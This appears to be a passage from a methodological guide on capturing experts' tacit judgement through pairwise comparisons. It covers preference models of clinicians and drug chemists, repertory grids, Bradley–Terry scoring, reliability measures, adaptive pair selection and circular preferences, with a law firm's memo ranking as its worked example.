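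where "opens with the answer" is 1 if the memo does so and 0 if it doesn't. Memo A opens with the answer and is eight pages long. Memo B doesn't, but is only four pages long. The log-odds are 1.5 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.7, which means that the partner has about a 67% chance of choosing A. The weights also reveal a trade-off that the partner could probably never have stated, since opening with the answer makes up for 7.5 extra pages.

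The memos need to vary because the model can't separate features that always occur together. If every memo that opened with the answer was also short, a preference only for short memos would explain the partner's choices equally well.

The test on unseen pairs matters because a model with enough features can fit any set of choices, including random ones. Even a perfect model won't predict every choice, because the partner is not perfectly consistent. If the partner picks their usual favourite in any pair 90% of the time, they will make the same choice on two occasions in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and no model can predict their choices more than 90% of the time. So if a firm finds 82% agreement between repeated choices, a model that is right 85% of the time is close to the 90% limit.

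Lewis Goldberg showed in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) that such a model can even be more accurate than the person it imitates. He used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell from 861 patients' personality test scores whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to the clinician's judgements, without using the actual diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the clinicians' judgements and 0.31 for their models' predictions. The usual explanation is that the model applies the clinician's policy consistently, while the clinician gets tired or distracted.

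That result does not necessarily show that the models had extracted the clinicians' expertise and removed the noise. In *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974), Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that random weights did about as well on the same patients (0.30), as long as each weight pointed in the right direction. Equal weights did slightly better (0.34). The clinicians' knowledge of which scores point towards psychosis was useful, but there is little sign that their sense of how much each score matters added anything. The clinicians were also rating patients, not comparing them, and neither they nor their models were very accurate.

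### A model of chemists' preferences

A team at Novartis used comparisons to do something similar with drug chemists, who constantly have to decide which molecules to make and test next and say they rely partly on intuition. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello et al., 2023), 35 of the company's chemists looked at pairs of molecules and chose which one they would follow up at an early stage of a project. The researchers deliberately kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and from instinct.

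The researchers began with two trial rounds of 220 pairs of molecules, with nine chemists in one and 14 in the other. Agreement between chemists was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. When the chemists saw 20 of the pairs again, they agreed with their own earlier choices more than they had with each other (an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.6). Some complained about what the researchers call "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules had an obvious problem. The researchers screened these out after the first round.

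In the main study, the researchers collected over 5,000 more choices and trained a neural network on them. The network calculates a score for each molecule from its structure, so it can score molecules that no chemist in the study saw. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a chemist will prefer one molecule to the other.

The researchers measured the network's accuracy by *AUROC*. Given one pair in which a chemist chose the left-hand molecule and another in which a chemist chose the right-hand one, AUROC is the probability that the network gives the left-hand molecule a higher chance of being chosen in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On pairs held back from training, AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 choices to over 0.74 with 5,000, and it was still rising when the study ended. On the pairs from the trial rounds, it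 was about 0.75. The network had learnt something about the chemists' preferences, but its predictions were far from perfect.

Choung and colleagues then compared the network's scores with many existing formulas for the properties of a molecule, including QED, which estimates how much a molecule resembles a drug. None of these had a correlation above 0.4 with the scores. The researchers see this as evidence that the scores capture something the formulas miss. That is plausible, since the network also predicted choices that were not in its training data, which it could not have done if its scores were pure noise. But a combination of several formulas might match the scores much better than any one of them does.

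The scores also separated approved drugs from molecules that a computer had generated by combining atoms systematically, and did so much better than QED. This was partly because the drugs were larger than the generated molecules, and QED tends to give large molecules low scores. When the researchers left out the larger molecules, QED did better.

The most interesting result for tacit knowledge comes from molecules that passed Novartis's written rules for filtering out bad candidates but got poor scores from the network. The team agreed that these molecules were unattractive, but could mostly explain why only in general terms, such as an unappealing mix of flexibility and complexity. They doubt that anyone could write explicit rules to catch all such cases. This was their subjective view of a few examples, so it is more an illustration than a test.

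This method can also lose knowledge that only one expert has. In the main study, the researchers did not show the same pair to several chemists, and they treated all 35 as a single judge. If one chemist knows something that the other 34 don't, the network will probably treat that chemist's choices as noise. A firm that wants to preserve one exceptional partner's judgement would need a separate model for that partner and enough of the partner's time to train it.

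The network also can't learn knowledge that the chemists had no chance to use. *The Chemical Imitation Game*, an essay on AI in chemistry, points out that an experienced chemist asks whether a molecule is affordable to make, whether it suits the biology of the disease and whether it is new enough to patent. The study's question didn't name a disease, so the chemists' choices reflect little of that reasoning.

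### Getting partial reasons back

Comparisons can still reveal some of the reasons behind experts' choices. Choung and colleagues averaged their network's scores for all the molecules that contained a particular fragment. Long chains of carbon atoms scored low, for example, and several kinds of ring common in existing drugs scored high. These averages show which fragments go with high scores, but not why chemists like them.

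Asking experts about particular cases instead of their general rule may also help. In Chen and colleagues' data, people's general priorities did not predict how much they rewarded long answers. But people who had asked for shorter answers when commenting on particular conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

In the 1950s, the psychologist George Kelly developed a method for this called the *repertory grid*. He wanted to find out how therapy patients saw the people in their lives without suggesting categories to them. The patient considered three people at a time, such as a parent, a friend and an employer, and said how two of them were alike and different from the third. Each answer gave a contrast in the patient's own words, such as "warm" against "distant". After several rounds with different sets of three, the patient placed every person on every contrast, which produced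 a grid.

A partner could do the same with memos. Shown memos A, B and F, the partner might say that A and B take a position while F only lists the options. Another set of three might produce the contrast between "gets to the point" and "wanders". The partner then ranks six memos on each contrast, and the firm looks at these rankings alongside the overall ranking from the partner's comparisons.

| Memo | Overall rank | "Takes a position" | "Gets to the point" |
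|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Ordering the six memos by "takes a position" puts 14 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the partner's overall ranking. "Gets to the point", the rule the partner would have given if asked, matches only nine, and a random order would match seven or eight on average. The grid has therefore produced a better candidate for the rule, in words a junior lawyer can understand.

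The contrast is still only a candidate. If the partner produces ten contrasts, one of them may fit six memos by luck, so the firm should try it on new ones. The partner may also decide that a memo "takes a position" because they like it. Nisbett and Wilson demonstrated this kind of error with a video of a teacher who had a foreign accent. Students who saw the teacher behave coldly disliked the accent, while students who saw the same teacher behave warmly found it attractive. Those who disliked the teacher insisted that the accent was part of the reason, but their dislike had changed how they heard it. The firm can check for this by asking someone else to judge which memos take a position, or by rewriting a memo so that it takes one and seeing whether the partner's choice changes.

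In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) think a good conversation can draw out far more than comparisons can. They object that a choice between A and B doesn't include the reasoning for why A is better, which they want for training language models. They also distrust what experts write alone, because experts skip steps that seem obvious to them. In their method, the expert talks through a decision with a partner who knows enough to follow but not enough to fill in the gaps. The partner notices when a step is missing and asks about it. The most demanding questions change something the expert has taken for granted. For example, a lawyer who prefers the shorter of two memos might be asked whether they would still prefer it if the client were a lawyer too.

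Zou and Xu tested this on judgements about fiction. They compared 20 explanations from such conversations with 20 that the same expert had written alone. Three language models scored all 40 without being told which were which. The conversations averaged 4.80 for how natural the reasoning seemed, against 1.30 for the solo writing. They scored somewhat higher for completeness and for considering alternatives, but with so few samples these differences could be due to chance. The solo writing contained significantly more information for its length.

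This is weak evidence that conversation brings out tacit knowledge. Zou and Xu played both roles themselves, so the results may depend on how well they work together and on what they hoped to find. A transcript of someone thinking aloud will also sound more like reasoning than a polished paragraph does. Above all, none of these scores measures whether the expert actually relies on the reasons given. A persistent questioner might just get a longer and more convincing version of the theories that Nisbett and Wilson described.

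The firm can test the explanation by giving it to a junior lawyer who has never worked with the partner, then checking how well that lawyer predicts which memo the partner will prefer in new pairs. If the junior does no better than colleagues who haven't read the explanation, then the explanation hasn't conveyed what the partner knows, however insightful it sounds. Conversation seems most useful for suggesting features that nobody had thought to measure, which the firm can then add to its model.

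### Whether a consistent judge is an expert

If a model can predict a partner's choices, the partner is following some policy, but that policy may not be a good one. For example, a partner who always picks the longer memo, even when the shorter one is better, is very easy to model.

Observing judges at work is one way to find out what their policies contain. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, had ten experienced examiners think aloud while ranking physical education exam scripts, four at a time. The examiners were supposed to judge each script as a whole, but nine went through every question or nearly every one. Three added up marks, although their instructions told them not to, and one of those three ranked the scripts by their totals without ever comparing them with each other.

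The argument that comparing removes noise assumes that people don't privately score each item. Some examiners evidently do, at least when an exam paper has many short questions with right and wrong answers. A memo has no such questions, but a partner who has spent years using a rubric might still privately score each memo with it.

The same study tested whether features that should not count affected the rankings. Spelling, grammar, crossings-out and untidy layout made no apparent difference. But scripts did worse if the handwriting was hard to read, or if the student had left a question blank rather than answered it wrongly, though neither would earn marks. Unlike the people choosing stockings, some examiners were aware of such risks. One started with a different script each time because otherwise "you end up with all the A's being number ones".

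The firm can look for similar problems by including irrelevant features in its model, such as the typeface or the author's seniority. If these features predict a partner's choices, something is probably wrong. Features such as length are harder to interpret. Lawyers favoured longer answers in the experiment with AI-written legal work, but a longer memo may be more thorough.

Kutchukian and colleagues discuss an influential argument by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn that experts who disagree can't all be experts. This might suggest that agreement with other experts is better evidence of skill than consistency with oneself. The chemists in Kutchukian and colleagues' study would do badly by that standard. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a chemist's selections on two occasions averaged 0.52, but between different chemists it averaged only 0.28. At least three quarters of the chemists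 agreed on just 8% of the molecules, and most of that agreement was about which molecules were bad.

Kutchukian and colleagues reply that agreement depends on the problem as well as the people. Several different molecules can lead to a successful drug for the same disease, so two chemists may choose different ones and both be right. The science is also still changing. The clinicians shared a belief about patients' drawings that was false, so agreement doesn't establish expertise either.

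It is better to ask whether the experts could have learnt what they seem to know. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied its successes among people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have been able to learn those cues through long practice with good feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast political events years ahead do not, because those outcomes are barely predictable. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, since people feel just as sure of intuitions they had no way to learn.

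The same expert can meet these conditions for one question and fail them for another. A partner learns within days whether a client understood a memo, because confused clients call back. The partner may not learn whether the legal advice was right until the client ends up in court years later, and often never finds out. The partner's choices are therefore more trustworthy on "Which memo is clearer?" than on "Which memo gives better advice?" If a firm asks only which memo is better, each choice will mix the two judgments, and the firm can't tell how much of it rests on experience that has been corrected by feedback.

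Medicinal chemists, similarly, soon find out whether a molecule is hard to make, but most never see one of their choices become a drug. The network's success at recognising approved drugs is some evidence that their preferences are sound. But chemists learn what a drug should look like partly by studying approved drugs, so they may favour molecules that look familiar and pass over promising ones that don't. To rule that out, Novartis would have to make and test some of the molecules its chemists rejected.

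## How to collect comparisons and turn them into a scale

Suppose the law firm has tried both formats, chosen comparisons, and now wants its eight partners to place 40 memos on one scale of quality. Before the partners start, the firm has to decide which memos to use, what to ask about them and which pairs to show. A statistical model can correct for some poor decisions afterwards, but it can't supply missing comparisons.

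### The memos and the question

The memos should run from poor to excellent and include several that are close in quality. Jones and Davies stress variety, because judges choose more easily and consistently between items that differ a lot. But Thurstone's theory implies that the firm can estimate the distances between memos only from pairs that partners sometimes decide differently. A partner's tacit knowledge also matters most in close cases, since a first-year associate can spot a hopeless memo.

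The firm should remove the authors' names. Whoever runs the exercise should first judge a few pairs to see how long each takes.

The question should be short and make clear whose point of view counts. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, mention a study in which 142 Brazilian legislators compared government ministries by choosing "the position you think your party would prefer". A legislator might personally have preferred a different one. For the firm, "Which memo would you rather send to this client?" is clearer than "Which memo is better?", because one partner might take "better" to mean more scholarly and another might take it to mean more useful.

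An overall question like this lets partners use everything they know, including what they can't name. A question about one quality, such as clarity, produces a score that is easier to interpret. If the firm wants both, it should collect two full sets of comparisons in separate sessions, because a partner who has just called a memo clearer may be inclined to call its advice sounder too.

### Pairs, packs and ties

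Choosing between two memos is the simplest task, but ranking several at once produces more comparisons per hour. *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering* (Walland, 2022) describes an exercise in which 15 examiners each judged 100 pairs of essays and ranked eight packs of ten. Ranking ten essays gives 45 pairwise comparisons. By Walland and Benton's timings, ranking a pack took about half an hour, enough time for only about eight separate comparisons.

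Those 45 pairs give less information than 45 separate judgements, because an examiner who misreads one essay may rank it wrongly against several others. Long rankings also change how people judge. In *How do people order stimuli?* (Kemp and Grace, 2014), 24 people ranked sets of 10 or 25 lines by length, sometimes with only one line visible at a time. They often worked out the order by first estimating each length or sorting the lines into groups. In another of the paper's experiments, when there were more lines or only one was visible at a time, people were faster at estimating each length as a percentage than at ranking the lines.

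It is safer to have a partner rank four or five memos at a time than ten. Nobody can usefully compare ten memos at once, so a partner who has to rank ten will probably rate each one in their head, which brings back the noise that comparing was supposed to remove.

You can also show the partner four memos and ask for the best and the worst. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two undecided, and the partner never has to hold a full ranking in mind.

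The firm must also decide whether to allow ties. Most studies don't, and Kinnear and colleagues included only studies that forced a choice. Forcing a choice does little harm when two memos are equal, because partners will split about evenly between them and the model will give them similar scores. A "no preference" button may save partners some frustration, but some will press it much more often than others, which adds a new kind of scale-use noise.

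If the firm allows ties, it can count each one as half a win for both memos. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses a model that treats ties this way. This loses some information, since ten ties between two memos give the same totals as five wins each.

### Which pairs to show

With *n* memos there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each memo can be paired with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. This soon becomes too many to compare, so a common guideline is to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are items.

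| Items | Possible pairs | Ten times the number of items | Comparisons as a share of possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 222% |
| 40 | 780 | 400 | 51% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 10,000 | 2% |

Experts need to judge only a fraction of the possible pairs, because two memos that are never compared directly can still be ranked through their comparisons with other memos. If memo A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A is probably better than C.

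*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) uses an analogy with electrical circuits to work out how much such indirect evidence is worth. Each comparison is a resistor of one unit, and the total resistance between two items is proportional to the variance of the estimated gap between them. If A has been compared only with B, and B with C, the two resistors are in series, so the estimated gap between A and C has twice the variance it would have after one direct comparison. But if A and C have both been compared with the same five memos, there are five such routes in parallel. The resistance falls to 2/5, so the indirect evidence is better than a single direct comparison. The analogy is exact for a model in which judges say how much better one item is, but only approximate when they just choose the better item.

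The comparisons must link all the memos, directly or through other memos. If the firm's litigators compare only litigation memos and its corporate lawyers compare only corporate ones, they produce two separate scales, and no calculation can show whether the best litigation memo is better than the best corporate one. A single comparison between a litigation memo and a corporate memo would join the scales, but their relative position would then depend entirely on that one judgement.

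The simplest way to avoid this is to draw pairs at random, while ensuring that every memo appears about equally often and that several partners see it. The software should also randomise which memo appears on the left and, as in the trial of both formats, show each partner a few earlier pairs again with the sides swapped.

### From wins to scores

Two similar formulas connect a memo's score, an estimate of its latent value *v*, to its chance of winning. Thurstone's law has several versions, which he called cases. The one in general use is *Case V*, in which the impressions of all items vary by the same amount, σ, and do so independently:

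P(A beats B) = Φ((v_A − v_B) / (σ√2))

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The √2 is there because the difference between two impressions varies more than either impression alone.

The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A beats B) = e^(v_A − v_B) / (1 + e^(v_A − v_B))

The log-odds of memo A beating memo B are the difference in their scores, v_A − v_B. If two memos have the same score, each wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring memo a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

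Suppose partners compare three memos, judging each pair ten times. A beats B 8 times, B beats C 7 times, and A beats C 9 times. Each memo appears in 20 comparisons, of which A wins 17, B wins 9 and C wins 4. The best-fitting scores make each memo's predicted number of wins under the model equal its actual number.

A computer finds them by repeated correction. Let each memo have a strength *s* = e^v, starting at 1. The method that Jones and Davies describe then updates each strength like this:

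new s_A = A's wins / (10/(s_A + s_B) + 10/(s_A + s_C))

In the first round, A's strength becomes 17/(5 + 5) = 1.7, B's becomes 0.9 and C's 0.4. In the second, they become 1.97, 0.78 and 0.32. Their ratios soon settle at about 3.96 to 1 to 0.43. Taking natural logarithms puts A at 1.38, B at 0 and C at −0.84.

| Comparison | Gap in scores | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
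| A against B | 1.38 | 79.8% | 80% |
| B against C | 0.84 | 69.8% | 70% |
| A against C | 2.22 | 90.2% | 90% |

Fitting Case V to the same results puts A at 0.81 and C at −0.50, measured in standard deviations of the difference between two impressions. These scores are smaller by a factor of about 1.7, but their relative spacing is almost the same, and the predicted win rates are within about a percentage point of the other model's. The choice between the two models rarely matters in practice.

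The fit is so close because the three results are consistent. If A had beaten C only five times out of ten, the best-fitting scores would predict win rates of 63% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 67% for A over C, against observed rates of 80%, 70% and 50%. No set of three scores could do much better, and such large gaps would suggest that one scale can't describe the partners' choices.

The zero is arbitrary, as on Thurstone's scale, so B's score of 0 does not mean that B is average or bad. The firm has to tie the scores to something outside the scale before it can say which memos are good enough to send.

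Each score also has a standard error:

standard error of A = 1/√(sum of p(1 − p) over all of A's comparisons)

Here p is the predicted chance that A wins. Each comparison of A with B adds 0.16 to the sum, but each comparison with C adds only 0.09, because A's win over C is more predictable and so less informative. A's standard error is 0.63.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.84 between B and C runs from about −0.4 to 2.0, so even after 20 comparisons per memo, the firm can't be sure that B is better than C.

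If a memo wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite, because a higher score always fits its record slightly better. Software usually prevents this by pulling extreme scores towards the middle, and the firm should be wary of the exact size of such a score.

### How many comparisons are enough

The usual summary of how precise the scores are is *scale separation reliability*, or SSR. It is the share of the variance in the scores that measurement error does not explain:

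SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each has a standard error of 0.5, SSR is (1 − 0.25)/1 = 0.75. If the memos varied more and the standard deviation were 2, the same standard errors would give an SSR of 0.94. A firm can therefore raise its SSR by adding a few very bad memos, without getting any better at telling the good ones apart.

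Kinnear and colleagues collected the raw data from 101 sets of comparisons of items including student work, images of solar eruptions and samples of cold-brew coffee. They recommend aiming for an SSR of at least 0.8, instead of the usual 0.7, and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough to reach it.

"Ten comparisons per item" means that the total number of comparisons is ten times the number of items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in about 20. An earlier meta-analysis of 49 datasets, by Verhavert and colleagues, counted appearances instead. It recommended 10 to 14 per item for a reliability of 0.7 and 26 to 37 for 0.9. Kinnear and colleagues' advice of about 20 appearances for a reliability of 0.8 falls between those two recommendations. They describe it as more lenient, but the studies mostly differ in the reliability they aim for.

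For the firm's 40 memos, the guideline means 400 comparisons, or 50 for each of the eight partners. At eight minutes a comparison, that is nearly seven hours per partner.

The higher threshold comes from checking SSR against *split-half reliability*, a more direct measure. To calculate it, a researcher randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits a separate scale to each group's comparisons and correlates the two sets of scores. The researcher repeats this, typically 100 times, and takes the middle value. Across all 101 datasets, the median SSR was 0.91, but the median split-half reliability was only 0.79.

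Part of that difference arises only because each group has half the comparisons. So Kinnear and colleagues also calculated SSR from half the judges, using the 64 datasets whose pairs they knew had not been chosen adaptively. When this SSR was above 0.8, the correlation between the two groups was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases. An SSR of 0.8 is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that a second panel of the same size would produce similar scores.

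The number of comparisons explained only 28% of the variation in SSR between datasets, and doubling it went with an increase in SSR of about 0.02. Three datasets had an SSR below 0.8 even though each item had appeared in over 100 comparisons. In all three, members of the public compared food or drink (cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza). People have different tastes in food, and collecting more comparisons will not make them agree.

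### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

Once partners have made some comparisons, the firm could use the results to choose the next pairs, which is called *adaptive* selection. Pairing memos with similar scores should achieve the same precision with fewer comparisons. A comparison between two equal memos adds 0.25 to the sum in the standard error formula, while a comparison in which one memo would win 91% of the time adds about 0.08.

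However, adaptive selection can make a scale look much more reliable than it is. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive selection can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 from random data.

If all 40 memos were equally good and the partners chose by tossing coins, some memos would still win more often in the first few rounds. An adaptive method would then mostly pair memos with similar records, so few later comparisons could show that the gap between lucky and unlucky memos was an accident. The scores would spread out, and the SSR formula would count most of that spread as real differences in quality.

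Real data show the same pattern. Among Kinnear and colleagues' datasets in which each item appeared fewer than 52 times, the average SSR was 0.92 with adaptive selection and 0.85 without it. The adaptive study of English essays mentioned earlier reported a reliability of 0.97. Researchers had judges compare every possible pair from a subset of those essays, which showed how far the scale had stretched. The corrected reliability was 0.84.

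According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), adaptive selection can exaggerate the scores themselves and may even affect their order. It also reports that concerns about inflated reliability led the company Digital Assess to make its system less adaptive, and that the largest platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* covers the dispute from Bramley's criticism to the fix that the original system's developers came up with.

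*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that nobody had proved that a Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model reaches the right scores when earlier answers determine which pairs to compare next. It proposes a version meant to guarantee that it does.

For a complete scale, the firm is better off with random pairs, as Jones and Davies advise. If it uses adaptive selection, it should set aside some random pairs and check how well the scores predict the judgments on them.

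Adaptive selection makes more sense when the firm needs only the best memo, for example as a model for new lawyers, because comparing two poor memos is then almost useless. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's method repeatedly asks for a comparison between the current leader and the highest-ranked memo not yet compared with it, and updates the ranking after every answer. It stops when the leader is unlikely to be much worse than the true best memo. In simulations that allowed a loss of up to 5%, this stopping rule saved 11 to 36% of the extra comparisons in the budget. The same savings have not yet been shown with people, and the method asks them how many times better one option is, which is harder than choosing the better one.

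### Circular choices

Both models assume that memos have a fixed order, so if A beats B more than half the time, and B beats C more than half the time, then A must also beat C more than half the time. Statisticians call this *weak stochastic transitivity*. If the comparisons violate it, the models will still produce scores, but *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) warns that they may be hard to interpret.

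In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) showed how transitivity can fail in a single person. He asked students to choose between gambles, each of which paid a stated amount if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

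The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the size of the black part. The difference in chance between neighbouring gambles was hard to see, so Tversky expected some students to ignore it and choose the larger prize. The difference between a and e was obvious, and he expected the same students to choose the better chance.

Eight of 18 students showed signs of circular preferences in a first session. Tversky then tested those eight over five weeks, and each student chose between the two options in every pair 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had some circular preferences. When interviewed, the students were almost sure that their choices had been consistent.

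A partner could do the same with memos. Suppose the partner prefers the memo that is more legally sound, but chooses the shorter one when the difference in soundness is small. If each memo in a series is slightly shorter and slightly less sound than the one before, the partner will choose the shorter of any two neighbours but prefer the first memo to the last.

Researchers dispute how often people really have circular preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) explains how someone can appear to have them without ever being inconsistent. In its example, a student repeatedly offers a professor a choice between two of three meeting places. The professor always picks the closer one, but teaches in a different building on each of three days. The professor's order of preference is consistent on any one day. Over many meetings, though, the professor picks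 the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that nearly all the results could come from people who switch between consistent orders in this way. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues disagree in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024). They compared several models on Tversky's data and four replications. A model with circular preferences fitted best for two thirds of the participants whose choices they could make predictions about. They also report that, with better statistical methods, three of Tversky's eight students show significant circularity, instead of the five he reported.

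Tversky designed the gambles to produce circular choices and selected the students most likely to make them. When he made the differences in chance larger, the number of students who met his criterion fell from 13 out of 36 to 6. So even if he was right that preferences can be circular, a firm need not expect many that are.

Circular choices also arise by accident, especially among memos of similar quality. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures their frequency as the share of all possible sets of three items that form a circle. Someone who chooses at random will average 25%, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are circular.

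The firm's random pairs are poorly suited to this check. A partner who judges 50 of the 780 pairs will have judged all three pairs in only two or three sets of three memos. The firm can fix this by having every partner also judge all 15 pairs from the same six memos, which takes about two hours per partner and provides 20 sets of three.

Regenwetter and colleagues point out that one reversed choice can create a single circle or a hundred, depending on where it falls. Among six memos, reversing the choice between the best and the worst creates four circles, while reversing a choice between two memos adjacent in rank creates none. Showing the partner the same three pairs again is more informative than counting circles, because an accidental circle will often disappear, while a real one will tend to come back in the same direction.

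If real circles are common, the firm may need a different kind of model. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) describes one that predicts the winner of each pair without placing everything in one order. Lee and Chen had in mind games that involve several skills, where a player can beat one kind of opponent and lose to another. The model can predict a partner's choices but can't give each memo a single score, so asking separately about soundness and brevity may be more useful to the firm.

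### Checking the judges

A check for circular choices may not reveal that a partner often picks the memo on the left, so the firm has to test for position bias directly. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* notes that a judge with a stable bias towards a position, a style or longer answers can still look consistent.

If sides are random, a partner with no bias who makes 50 comparisons should pick the left-hand memo between about 18 and 32 times. Software can also estimate the bias along with the scores. The package that *Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes does this with the same adjustment that it uses for home advantage in sport:

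log-odds that A wins = v_A − v_B + h

Here A is the memo on the left. If *h* is 0.41, the left-hand memo wins 60% of comparisons between equal memos. Randomising the sides stops this bias from favouring any particular memo, but the bias still adds noise.

The firm can find a partner who judges differently from the rest by comparing each choice with the model's prediction. In the example with three memos, the model gives A an 80% chance of beating B, so picking A differs from the prediction by 0.2 and picking B differs by 0.8. Everyone makes some surprising choices, but a partner who makes far more than the others is called a *misfit*. That partner may have understood the question differently, or may have been careless, in which case many of the choices were probably also very quick.

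A common rule is to remove judges whose misfit is more than two standard deviations above the average. Jones and Davies call this cut-off arbitrary. In their experience, removing one judge and refitting the scores can create new misfits, and they rarely learn much from the statistic. If the firm removes someone, it should at least check whether the scores change.

A gentler method is to give less weight to unreliable judges. The model in *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) estimates each judge's reliability and the quality of the items together. This works well for careless judges, but when nobody knows the right answers, a partner who disagrees with the other seven for a good reason can also look unreliable.

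The firm can check the panel as a whole with split-half reliability, which is the correlation *r* between the scales produced by two halves of the panel. Eight partners can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the firm can try them all. Each group makes only half the comparisons, so *r* will understate the reliability of the full panel. A standard correction is 2r/(1 + r), which turns 0.70 into 0.82. Kinnear and colleagues note that the usual justification for this correction doesn't apply to comparisons, but in their data the correction brought split-half reliability closer to SSR.

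Eight judges is a small panel, and Kinnear and colleagues cite advice to use at least ten. Among the studies they collected, the one with the lowest split-half reliability (0.26) had nine novice judges and a respectable SSR of 0.76, so the firm should not rely on SSR alone.

### Noise or two schools of thought

When partners disagree, the firm needs to know whether they are making random errors or want different things. It can find out by comparing how often each partner gives the same answer to a repeated pair with how often partners agree with one another on the 15 pairs that everyone judged.

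If partners repeat their own choices 65% of the time and agree with one another 64% of the time, most of the disagreement is noise, and more comparisons will average it out. If they repeat their own choices 85% of the time but agree with one another only 60% of the time, they have stable views that differ, as the drug chemists in the last section did.

Stable differences between partners are a problem for the model when the partners fall into groups. Suppose four partners value brevity and four value completeness. Memo A is short, memo B is exhaustive and memo C is in between. The first group ranks them A, C, B and the second ranks them B, C, A, and each partner follows their group's order 90% of the time. In the pooled data, every memo wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. The partners appear unable to tell the memos apart, even though each has a strong preference.

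When the partners fall into three schools of thought, pooling their choices can even produce a circle. Suppose a third of them rank the memos A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. A majority will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though no single partner's choices are circular. The professor's three classrooms produced the same kind of circle in one person's choices.

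The usual split-half figure can hide the presence of two schools among the partners. If there are four partners in each school, 18 of the 35 possible splits put two from each school in both groups. These balanced groups may agree quite well on the qualities that everyone values, and since they make up more than half of the splits, the median correlation will probably come from one of them. The firm should therefore look at the lowest correlations as well. If one split gives a much lower correlation than the rest, it may separate the two schools. With so many splits, one will have a low correlation by chance, so the firm should check that the same split gives a low correlation in new comparisons.

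It should then read some of the memos on which the two groups disagree most. The disagreement may come from the question. If one group imagined a client who is a lawyer and the other imagined a client who is not, specifying the type of client in the question will remove most of the disagreement.

If the disagreement remains, the firm should fit a separate scale for each school. A new lawyer can learn from either scale how to write a memo that some partners will admire, but a memo written to suit the average may please neither group. If the firm still needs one scale, for instance to set a common standard for the memos it sends out, someone has to decide how much weight to give each school. If the firm pools the comparisons instead, the school whose partners made more of them will get more weight.

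## What a ranking leaves out and how to restore it

Once the law firm has fitted scores to its comparisons, it knows which memos its partners prefer. It still doesn't know whether any memo is good enough to send, how much the difference between two memos matters, or how these memos compare with a separate set, such as last year's.

Comparisons can't show whether a memo is good enough because they depend only on differences. Suppose the firm adds the same constant, *k*, to every memo's latent value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B become

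(v_A + k) − (v_B + k) = v_A − v_B

which is what they were before. The three memos in the last section had scores of 1.38, 0 and −0.84. Scores of 11.38, 10 and 9.16 predict exactly the same results. More comparisons make the gaps between memos more precise, but they never show where "good enough" lies.

For the same reason, two sets of memos end up on separate scales if no comparison links them. The firm can add a different constant to each set's scores without changing any prediction.

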